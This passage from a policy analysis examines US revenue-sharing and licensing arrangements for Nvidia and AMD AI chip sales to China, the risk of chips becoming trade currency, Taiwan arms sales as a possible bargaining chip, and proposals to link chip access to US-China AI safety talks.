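Beijing announced no concession when Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, but Nvidia made one, agreeing that the US government would collect a quarter of the proceeds. Four months earlier, Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to hand over 15 per cent of what they earned from weaker chips. These payments are not linkage with China, because an American company pays and the Chinese government gives up nothing. They have still added to a fear that chips are becoming ordinary trade currency, which Washington will spend whenever it wants money, investment or goodwill. That fear combines four claims:

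- One sale sets the price of the next, so a President who has sold a weaker chip finds it harder to refuse a stronger one.
- Buyers learn to create grievances that they can later trade away for chips.
- Allies that Washington asks to restrict their own companies stop believing that security is the reason.
- The United States weakens the national-security defence that its controls rely on in trade law.

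### The 15 per cent share

The August 2025 arrangement came out of a meeting between Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which AMD had made for the Chinese market. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down.

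The government was slow to write the deal down. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*, reported that by late August officials had stated an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had not published a regulation requiring it. Several of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences by then, but the company said it could not ship to them until officials explained how the payment would work. It also warned investors that a demand for a share of its revenue might expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

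AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, and 15 per cent of that is about $59 million.

### The H200 licences

For the H200, Trump raised the share to 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set out the conditions for a licence in January 2026. An exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for their chips, and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

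The money comes from a separate proclamation, not from these conditions. Trump signed it on 14 January, and it imposes a 25 per cent import duty on a narrow class of advanced chips. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts chips for American data centres, laboratories, start-ups and most other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the proclamation works with these conditions. The chips are made outside the United States and must enter the country for testing before they go to China, which triggers the duty. Companies can often reclaim duties on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

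Charging the duty when the chips enter the United States avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form. The proclamation justifies the duty by finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, since it fully manufactures only about a tenth of those it needs. But the duty falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, so it does little to reduce that dependence.

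| | August 2025 arrangement | January 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X |
| Government's share | 15% of revenue from China | 25% of the chips' value on import |
| Legal form | Agreement with the companies; no regulation by late August 2025 | Import duty, alongside a published licensing rule |
| Known sales to China | About $390 million of MI308 chips in late 2025 | $2.4 billion of Nvidia's chips in one quarter of 2026 |

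Sales under the new terms started slowly. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In the quarter it reported in November, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). If customs officers valued those chips at their full sale price, the government collected about $600 million, which is less than it spends in an hour.

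### Whether one sale sets the price of the next

Huang told two House committees in an interview on 1 December 2026 how he and Trump negotiated the government's share of Nvidia's China chip sales. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the transcript that Trump opened at 50 per cent, Huang offered 15, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25. Lawmakers then asked about Blackwell, the stronger generation of chips that the United States has not allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25 per cent on those chips.

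Huang's account is the best evidence for the claim. His counter-offer matched the share he had agreed for the H20, so at least one side started from the old price. He then treated the H200's price as reasonable for Blackwell. Nothing in the reported exchange suggests that anyone estimated how much the sales would harm security and set the price to match. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 by the Institute for Progress's estimate, while the government's share rose by only two-thirds. But Huang is only one party to the conversation, and he repeatedly told the committees that he could not recall other details.

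A sale can also create pressure to complete more sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. This does not show that Kessler was after the revenue, since he had a policy to carry out and Nvidia was lobbying for it.

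House committee files show that companies sought permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about a quarter, although some of the rest may have been waiting for a decision. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. The entries date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Trump said in August 2025 that he was open to selling China a version of Blackwell, but more than a year later no such sale had taken place, and Congress may soon forbid one.

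The precedent matters more for diplomacy than for revenue. Nvidia has faced a rising price, but Beijing has conceded nothing for access to the chips, unless the H20 was in fact traded for magnets. A Chinese negotiator can reasonably expect to get the next chip on the same terms, by waiting for Nvidia to bargain with the White House.

### Grievances made for trading

A government that wants chips can create a dispute and offer to settle it. This is worthwhile if q × v is greater than c, where q is the probability that Washington will give up the chips to end the dispute, v is the value of the chips to the government that starts it, and c is what that government loses from the dispute. In the earlier invented example, the chips are worth 6 to China and it loses 1 by suspending a profitable trade, so the dispute is worth starting if q is above one-sixth. If Beijing puts q at 0.1, it does better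 to leave the trade alone. If one successful bargain raises q to 0.3, starting a dispute has an expected gain of 1.8, against a loss of 1.

Rare earth controls are the obvious example of a restriction that became valuable because it could be traded away, and China's antitrust case against Nvidia is a smaller one. In 2024, Chinese regulators began investigating Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment. Gordon noted that Beijing has often used antitrust cases to answer American export controls, and that Chinese officials were asking whether a company that obeys those controls discriminates against Chinese customers. According to the White House, China agreed as part of the October 2025 truce to end its investigations of American chip companies, so Beijing got some credit in the negotiation for dropping cases it had started.

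But the Mellanox investigation started while the Biden administration was still refusing to negotiate over chips. Regulators could not have expected to trade it for access, so retaliation is the more likely motive. Governments also create grievances under a strict ban, and later look for ways to use them. China also passed up a good opportunity to create another grievance in November 2026, when it kept its mineral ban suspended despite new American chip rules.

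A cash fee rewards starting disputes less than barter does. If Washington published one price and one set of conditions, a Chinese company would need money and a clean record, and a new dispute would not help it. The H200 arrangement comes fairly close to this on paper, but in practice two men haggled over the price in private, so companies learn that access to the President is worth paying for. The claim about grievances is therefore strongest for bargains between governments, such as chips for minerals, and fairly weak for the revenue share.

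### What allies are asked to believe

Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of chipmaking machines by their own companies, largely because Washington asked them to. Their ministers have to tell those companies that the lost sales serve a security purpose. That argument is harder to make when Nvidia may sell to Chinese companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, and both companies were on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies with such links. The department added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. A Dutch official could fairly ask why Washington takes a quarter of the proceeds from a sale to Tencent while a Dutch company gives up its own sales.

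A draft US rule from early 2026 would also have asked foreign governments, including partners, for investment or security guarantees in return for large numbers of chips. An ally facing such a demand would have one more reason to see the controls as trade policy.

The argument is a prediction about how governments will behave, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Allies have their own security interests, and Japan has reason to worry about Chinese military power whatever the United States sells. Washington also does not depend entirely on allies' trust, because it can use the foreign direct product rule against their companies. Congress may soon require it to do so through the MATCH Act. The act's sponsors evidently do not expect persuasion to be enough, but allied controls were already looser than American ones before chip access had a price.

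Chatham House complained on behalf of the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan that American policy keeps changing, which is a separate problem from putting a price on access. A fixed fee that lasted ten years might bother allies less than a ban that three officials suspended, restored and suspended again. The United States has offered neither policy since 2025.

### The security exception in trade law

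In December 2022, China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the American chip controls. The main WTO agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, generally forbids members from banning or limiting exports. It makes an exception for certain actions that a government considers necessary to protect its "essential security interests". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides when the exception applies.

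A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over the transit of goods. It held that a government must invoke the exception in good faith and cannot simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. Lawyers for China could now cite the 25 per cent share, the haggling over it and Lutnick's hope of making Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology to argue that Washington regards the chips as a product to sell for profit.

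The American answer is better than critics sometimes allow. Governments routinely charge for fighter jets and license each sale, which doesn't mean the jets have no military importance. A control can serve security and still permit some sales, particularly when the exporter must test the chips and name the remote users. But the comparison is weak because the United States sells jets to friendly countries, while it wrote the chip controls specifically to restrain China.

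Charging for exports is also less of a problem under WTO rules than banning them, because the general prohibition on export restrictions does not cover duties, taxes and other charges. The US Constitution, however, forbids taxes on exports and permits embargoes, so a ban carries less legal risk than a fee under domestic law.

Even a clear defeat at the WTO would have limited effect. Its appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can file an appeal that nobody will decide. The United States did this after panels ruled in December 2022 against its steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had also defended on security grounds. A defeat would mostly make American diplomats less persuasive when they object to another country's use of the same security exception. China, for example, also describes its rare-earth licences as security measures.

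### Chips for investment

The Trump administration has offered chips to friendly governments in return for money and alignment with the United States. When Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to prevent chips from being diverted. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced large purchases of American chips during the same trip.

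These bargains mix two kinds of linkage. Tying chip sales to security rules against leakage is substantive, because the rules directly address a risk that the sales create. The demand for investment is tactical, since a data centre in Texas does nothing to keep a chip in Abu Dhabi away from a Chinese military laboratory. That demand may still be good for the United States if the security rules are sound enough on their own.

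The licences came later than the announcements. In December 2025 Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Commerce Department that it had approved tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, for the UAE and Saudi Arabia the month before. In the letter, published by Meeks's office, they objected to both countries' human rights records and close relations with China, and described the H200 decision as part of the same pattern.

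Officials then considered making such bargains the general rule. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March 2026 that a draft framework might require countries to invest in American AI data centres, or give security guarantees, before receiving 200,000 chips or more. The draft would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). A government that met the terms would have known roughly what access it would get, whereas the Gulf states had to negotiate to find out.

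The Commerce Department withdrew the draft eight days after the Reuters report. An official told reporters that the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that on 16 March the department invited groups of American companies to propose packages of AI chips, software and services for export.

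The United States therefore never adopted a general rule that ties chips to investment. It has individual agreements with Gulf governments and licences that officials grant one at a time. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that contains the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so officials can keep asking each government for concessions without having to publish their requests.

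### The case for a price

Defenders of the fee first argue that the ban was weak. While it was in force, Chinese companies obtained smuggled American chips and rented others abroad, and the US government earned nothing from either. A licensed sale brings in money and also requires the seller to identify the buyer and its remote users, information that may be worth more to the government than $600 million.

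They also argue that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He told the House committees that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

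Beijing has largely undermined this part of the case for bargaining with chips by limiting its own companies' purchases. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and that each company had to say how many it wanted and why. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. By then, Chinese chips already dominated the domestic market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

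Chinese manufacturers cannot yet meet all the demand for AI chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick that one of Huawei's newer chips, the 910D, was a step backward from the 910C, and cited a report that Beijing was rationing the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Beijing can fill the gap with H200s and keep the rest of the market for Huawei, so American sales relieve a shortage without creating much dependence. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, an objection that charging a fee does not address. The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), which also reported Pottinger's remarks.

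The most persuasive argument for charging for access is flexibility. Officials can raise a fee, narrow the list of buyers or tighten testing, while a ban on a given chip is either on or off. But a fee is a poor way to limit quantity. Chinese companies that badly need compute will pay 25 per cent more and keep buying, and if the danger grows quickly with each additional chip, a cap is safer. H200 sales have been limited mostly by the cap on shipments, the applications BIS did not approve and Beijing's own restrictions. Officials who want flexibility could keep the US limits and drop the fee.

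### What the November tightening tested

In November 2026 the administration issued its broadest new chip controls, even though chip access already had a price. This suggests that chips have not become ordinary currency, because the administration would then have found it hard to restrict them. The Treasury, which receives the government's revenue, helped direct the controls, so an income of a few hundred million dollars did not hold it back. Morrison Foerster sees the same trend over a longer period, with BIS expanding the controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022.

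The test is incomplete because the administration has shown that it can tighten the controls where it earns nothing, but has not yet had to give up a fee to do so. The rule closed off chips that Chinese companies were renting abroad, for which Washington had never charged. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, the chips that carry the 25 per cent duty. Nvidia stopped its H200 sales itself. Colette Kress, its acting chief executive after Huang resigned, announced the decision on 17 November, a day after BIS filed the rule, and the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Huang has since returned, and a later management could resume sales under the same licensing policy.

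A larger financial interest might change the government's behaviour. Trump told the New York Post in early December that he had considered taking a government stake in Nvidia, and Cameron cites a Semafor report that officials take the idea seriously. The government's 25 per cent share brings in income only from chips it has allowed to go to China. As a shareholder, it would lose money from any control that reduced Nvidia's sales, including controls it has never put a price on.

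## Taiwan as part of a bargain

Trump has also talked about using arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining tool with China. After his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he told Fox News that he was holding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and that the decision "depends on China". The quotation in the title of Associated Press' *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) comes from the same interview. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims the island and has vowed to take it by force if necessary. Taiwan would be harder to include in a deal over chips than rare earths or soybeans would.

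### Why Taiwan differs from minerals and tariffs

Taiwanese companies make more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including most of the AI chips that the United States controls. A bargain over those chips would endanger their supply if it made war over Taiwan more likely. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), an explainer from the Hindustan Times, cites Bloomberg Economics' estimate that a war between the United States and China over the island would, in the worst of five scenarios, cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of its output.

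Beijing does not treat Taiwan's status as negotiable. Xi said in his New Year's message for 2026 that nobody could stop unification, and he told Trump in May that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries. No number of chips will persuade China to give up its claim. China can offer only to behave differently, for example by flying fewer military aircraft near the island. Washington, by contrast, can change its official position on Taiwan, cut arms sales or refuse visits by Taiwanese leaders.

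Taiwan has no seat at these talks. In the earlier example, a deal that left it worse off by 10 still satisfied both signatories. Concessions about Taiwan are even more tempting, because most of the harm falls on Taiwan. Suppose that Washington offers a statement opposing Taiwanese independence, instead of chips, in exchange for rare earths, and that the statement leaves the United States worse off by 1 and is worth 8 to China. With the same values for the minerals as before, each government gains 5. Trading chips would have gained them only 2 and 3, so both would prefer to trade the statement.

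The weak point in this calculation is the cost of 1 assigned to the statement. If the statement also made an attack more likely, or led Japan to doubt American promises, it might cost the United States more than 4, and chips would have been the better offer. An official who wants a deal has little reason to look for such costs. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, told the Associated Press that one of Taiwan's "nightmare scenarios" was to be bargained over without taking part in the talks.

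### What the United States has promised

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, when Washington moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The Act directs the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability" and leaves the President and Congress to decide which arms those are. It sets no timetable, so a President can delay a particular sale for a long time without clearly breaking the law.

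In a communiqué with Beijing in August 1982, the United States said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. President Ronald Reagan wrote in an accompanying memorandum that the reduction was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. He also gave Taiwan what became known as the Six Assurances, including that Washington had not set a date for ending arms sales and would not change its position on the island's sovereignty.

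The assurance that matters most for bargaining is about consulting China on arms sales to Taiwan, and sources word it differently. Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the wording in *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* as the United States "has not agreed to consult" China on the sales. Read literally, that describes what Reagan had conceded in 1982 and does not forbid a later president to raise the subject. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026) describes the assurance as an agreement not to consult, but notes that Congress never wrote the assurances into law. Doshi says successive presidents have treated the consultation assurance as binding.

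Trump said that he and Xi had discussed arms sales to Taiwan "in great detail", and dismissed the 1982 assurances to Taiwan by saying that 1982 was a long time ago. Discussing the sales with Xi broke with more than forty years of custom, but probably did not violate a statute.

### Delayed arms and a refused stopover

In 2025 the Trump administration effectively refused to let Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, stop over in New York. It also halted his defence minister's visit to Washington and withheld approval of a $400 million arms package. In the same months it allowed sales of the H20 chip. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists that September, described all four decisions as concessions that Beijing had won by holding out the prospect of a summit. But the contributor offered no evidence that any official had linked the chip sales to the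 stopover.

Later events fit that account less well. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2025 Update* (Gomez, 2025) reports that American policy on Taiwan did not change significantly when Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October. In December, the same month Trump allowed the H200 sales, the administration approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, and Beijing responded with live-fire drills around the island. The arms package is hard to explain if Trump was making concessions to Beijing across the board.

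Congress informally cleared the $14 billion package, which includes Patriot interceptors and other air-defence missiles, in January 2026, but the White House has not sent the required formal notification. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Beijing reportedly warned that it would cancel the trip if Trump approved the sale. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought that Washington might keep waiting because the leaders would meet twice more that year. Frequent summits help Beijing because Washington always has another meeting to protect. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported that the White House was still holding the package when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

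The administration says it needs the weapons for its war with Iran. *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026) gives this explanation some support. In it, Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence analyst, says that manufacturers could not make missiles fast enough and that he did not think the issue was political. Some stalled sales date from before Trump's return to office, and Taiwan received five long-delayed F-16 fighter jets in October and November. Doshi counters that the weapons in the new package would not come from American stocks and would take years to arrive. A shortage explains late deliveries better than it explains a missing notification, and Trump himself said the decision depended on China.

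Earlier presidents delayed arms sales too. The German Marshall Fund counts the current delay as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, and says that worries about cooperation with Beijing were often behind the earlier ones. Unlike his predecessors, Trump has openly linked the delay to relations with Beijing, which gives Beijing reason to think that pressure may work. Lianhe Zaobao's *美选后政局与晶片管制添变数 APEC峰会或成对台分水岭* (2026) notes that Republicans lost their majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but the new majorities cannot send the arms sale notification for him.

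### What Xi asked for and what each side reported

For decades American officials have said that the United States does not "support" Taiwanese independence. Xi wants them to say that they "oppose" it. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) reports that Beijing made the request privately in 2025 and that Xi made it publicly at the White House on 24 September 2026. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told Gan and Jiang that "oppose" implies an active effort to contain the people Beijing regards as separatists. She expected China to use any change of wording to undermine Taiwanese confidence in American support.

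The two governments have published very different accounts of their meetings. After the May summit, the White House left Taiwan out of its readout and fact sheet. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Chinese officials reported an "impression" that the United States did not accept Taiwan's moving towards independence. Trump had given them some grounds for this impression. The Online Citizen's *Trump warns Taiwan against independence after Beijing summit with Xi Jinping* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent." He also said he had made "no commitment either way" on Taiwan.

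In September the White House again left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the Xi-Trump talks, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In November Xi warned of "great turbulence" if the United States stopped doing the right thing. Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Trump kept to the old wording in his reply, saying that his country "does not support" Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

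### Did chips enter the bargaining over Taiwan?

The public evidence contains no exchange of chips for a concession on Taiwan, in either direction.

| Event | Connection with chips |
|---|---|
| Refused stopover and H20 sales, 2025 | Close in time; the link is a commentator's inference |
| $11 billion arms package and H200 decision, December 2025 | Same month, but only one of them favoured Beijing |
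| $14 billion arms package held, 2026 | Trump tied it to China but named no price |
| Xi's requests, September 2026 | Taiwan and chip controls both on his list; no known offer to trade one for the other |
| Taiwan's plan for its own chip controls, June 2026 | Reported link, in talks between Taipei and Washington |

When Trump called the arms package a negotiating chip, he was pressing Beijing to buy more American goods and help pressure Iran. The Associated Press did not report that he wanted anything related to AI. Its article *Trump welcomes China’s leader ahead of vital Washington summit* (2026) reports that Xi wanted a permanent halt to the arms sales and looser limits on chips, but making both requests does not amount to offering to trade one for the other.

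Beijing's account of the September meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), covers AI and Taiwan in separate paragraphs. Xi said the two countries should not "guard against each other" on AI, which is probably a complaint about the chip controls. He also said that opposing Taiwan independence would lay a "solid foundation" for cooperation and for relations in general. This is a very broad form of linkage, because it makes Taiwan a condition for everything. Even so, the two governments launched a dialogue on AI at that summit without settling Taiwan.

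The clearest link between Taiwan and chips is in Washington's dealings with Taipei. In June, Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that Taiwanese officials were considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China. Unauthorised exports of these chips were not then a crime in Taiwan. *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an account of the Bloomberg report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the controls as part of Taiwan's trade talks with the United States. Taiwan had also pledged $250 billion of investment in American chipmaking.

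Lai's government has therefore already done much of what Washington wanted and won funding for the arms from a divided legislature, but it now depends on Washington to do its part. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes Lai as "twisting in the wind" while Trump decides.

### Proposals for a wider settlement

More people have warned against a settlement covering both Taiwan and technology than have proposed one in detail. The best-known academic proposal for a grand bargain, which the political scientist Charles Glaser published in *International Security* in 2015, did not include chips. He suggested that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan if China settled its maritime disputes peacefully and accepted a lasting American military role in East Asia.

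The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* links AI chips to Taiwan but does not propose trading concessions on either. It recommends that Washington use the American AI industry's dependence on Taiwanese suppliers to explain, at home and to Beijing, why stability around the island matters. The argument is more persuasive in Beijing if Chinese companies also rely on chips made in Taiwan. Selling them Nvidia chips could then slightly increase what China would lose in a war, while a complete ban would reduce it. But Beijing has limited its companies' purchases of those chips, and the loss might matter little in a decision about unification.

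Trump, however, told Fox News that he would like everybody making chips in Taiwan to come to America, and TSMC has committed $165 billion to a site in Arizona. The more of its chips the United States makes at home, the less it would lose economically from a war over the island, and the less it would appear to give up by making a concession on Taiwan.

### The case for including Taiwan

Supporters of bargaining can argue that if the worst case would cost $10.6 trillion, cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth about $106 billion, more than seven times the price of the arms package. Delaying some missiles, or changing one verb, would be a small concession if it made an attack that much less likely. Improve the News, a digest of opposing opinions, includes a version of this argument, in which provocative gestures push Beijing towards action it would not otherwise take. The same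 commentary suggests making arms sales conditional on military reforms in Taiwan, a substantive link that would not involve Beijing.

Chinese flights offer some evidence that Beijing showed restraint while Trump withheld the arms. Wu and Lai report about 5,448 sorties towards Taiwan in 2025 and 2,401 in 2026 up to 12 November, roughly half the 2025 pace. But China also sent its coast guard to patrol off the island's east coast in June, and more than 100 ships took part in unannounced drills near Taiwan and Japan. Arthur Wang, a Taiwanese specialist on relations with China, told Wu and Lai that Chinese exercises increasingly rehearse a blockade. The decline in flights may only mean that Beijing has changed its methods.

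That substitution would make any promise of restraint hard to enforce. If Beijing agreed to reduce flights, it could use ships instead, and the two governments would argue over what a broader promise to avoid coercion covered. They already have such a dispute over the 1982 communiqué. Beijing points to the American promise to reduce arms sales, while Washington points to Reagan's condition, which he put in a separate document that China did not sign. Doshi puts all American arms sales to Taiwan from 1950 to 2024 at nearly $56 billion, so the $14 billion package equals about a quarter of that.

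### The case against

Opponents agree about the cost of a war but disagree about what makes one likely. Doshi argues that peace has rested on arming Taiwan while assuring Beijing that the United States does not support independence and would accept any peaceful settlement that the Taiwanese agreed to. If a weaker defence raises the probability of war by one percentage point, the delay has an expected cost of the same $106 billion. Neither side can measure the probability, so the figure shows only how costly a wrong judgement could be.

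The delay also affects politics in Taiwan. Its legislature approved a special budget that covers the pending package, over objections from some members of the opposition Kuomintang, who wanted to fund only sales that Washington had formally approved. If the sale fails, they will look right, and Lai will find the next defence budget harder to pass. Doshi adds that 34 per cent of people in one Taiwanese survey considered the United States credible, down from 45 per cent in 2021. Trump's remarks in May cannot explain all of that fall, and polling cited by Wu and Lai found that belief that American soldiers would come to the island's aid had changed little over five years.

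Doshi found in Tokyo that many Japanese saw the decision on the package as a test of whether Trump would trade other countries' security for calm with Beijing.

Manoj Joshi, of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, pointed out in the Hindustan Times explainer that Trump may use the package to obtain concessions, but Beijing can use the prospect of concessions to delay the package further. The German Marshall Fund thinks that China already takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing, and that it will react more angrily the longer Washington waits. Beijing has broken off other talks because of arms sales before, including talks on nuclear arms control in 2024. The fund recommends starting soon, with a small part of the package.

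### What Washington could take back

| Concession | How Washington could reverse it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI chips | Revoke them or refuse new ones | Delivered chips, which work for years |
| Access to rented compute | Require a licence, as in November 2026 | Models that Chinese companies have already trained |
| Delay of an arms package | Notify Congress | Lost time, and perhaps a later place in the queue |
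| Promise to reduce arms sales | Resume or increase them | A text that Beijing can cite for decades |
| Statement opposing independence | Return to the old wording | Doubts in Taiwan, and a Chinese charge of bad faith |

Chip sales cannot be fully reversed, but the damage is limited because Washington can count the processors it has sold, and they lose value as newer ones appear. A change of position on Taiwan would be harder to reverse because it would alter what people expect. A future President could restore "does not support" in a single speech, but Beijing would treat the old phrase as a new provocation, and Taiwanese voters would know that Washington had once given it up. Such statements can matter for decades. According to Joshi, China still aims to hold the United States to its 1982 promise.

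This durability would make a Taiwan concession valuable to Beijing. Chinese officials have good reason to doubt an offer of chips, because the next President or BIS could withdraw it, whereas Trump would deliver a statement on Taiwan in full on the day he made it. They might offer more for the statement. But their concessions so far in the truce, such as pausing their ban on mineral exports, are temporary, while a statement opposing Taiwanese independence would have no expiry date.

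## Trading chips for AI safety commitments, or keeping the two apart

Negotiators created the link between chips and rare earths, and either government could drop it, but chips are inherently connected to AI safety because developers need compute to train and run the models that worry both governments. Both countries have a reason to cooperate, since a terrorist who used an American or a Chinese model to make a biological weapon could harm either of them. Washington could offer access to chips in return for Chinese safety commitments, but specialists disagree about whether it should.

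### From Geneva to Beijing

The Biden administration held one round of official talks with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the talks in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the United States sent technical experts, who described the risks they thought both countries shared, while China sent diplomats, who complained about the chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) similarly write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, for the Brookings Institution, that the Chinese team consisted of political and foreign-policy officials and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

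The two accounts explain the failure differently. McGuire concluded that Beijing saw safety talks as a way to get better technology. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, which the governments could correct by sending both senior officials and technical experts. Both accounts are American, and McGuire helped run the policy that the Chinese diplomats were criticising.

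In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety then lapsed until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace their revival to 7 April that year, when the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic shared the model only with selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

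When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed the plan on 19 May but described a broader purpose, making AI contribute to "the progress of human civilization". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

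### Easing the controls for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for a pact on AI safety. According to the news site Domino Theory, he told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression". He argued that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so Washington should not treat them as non-negotiable.

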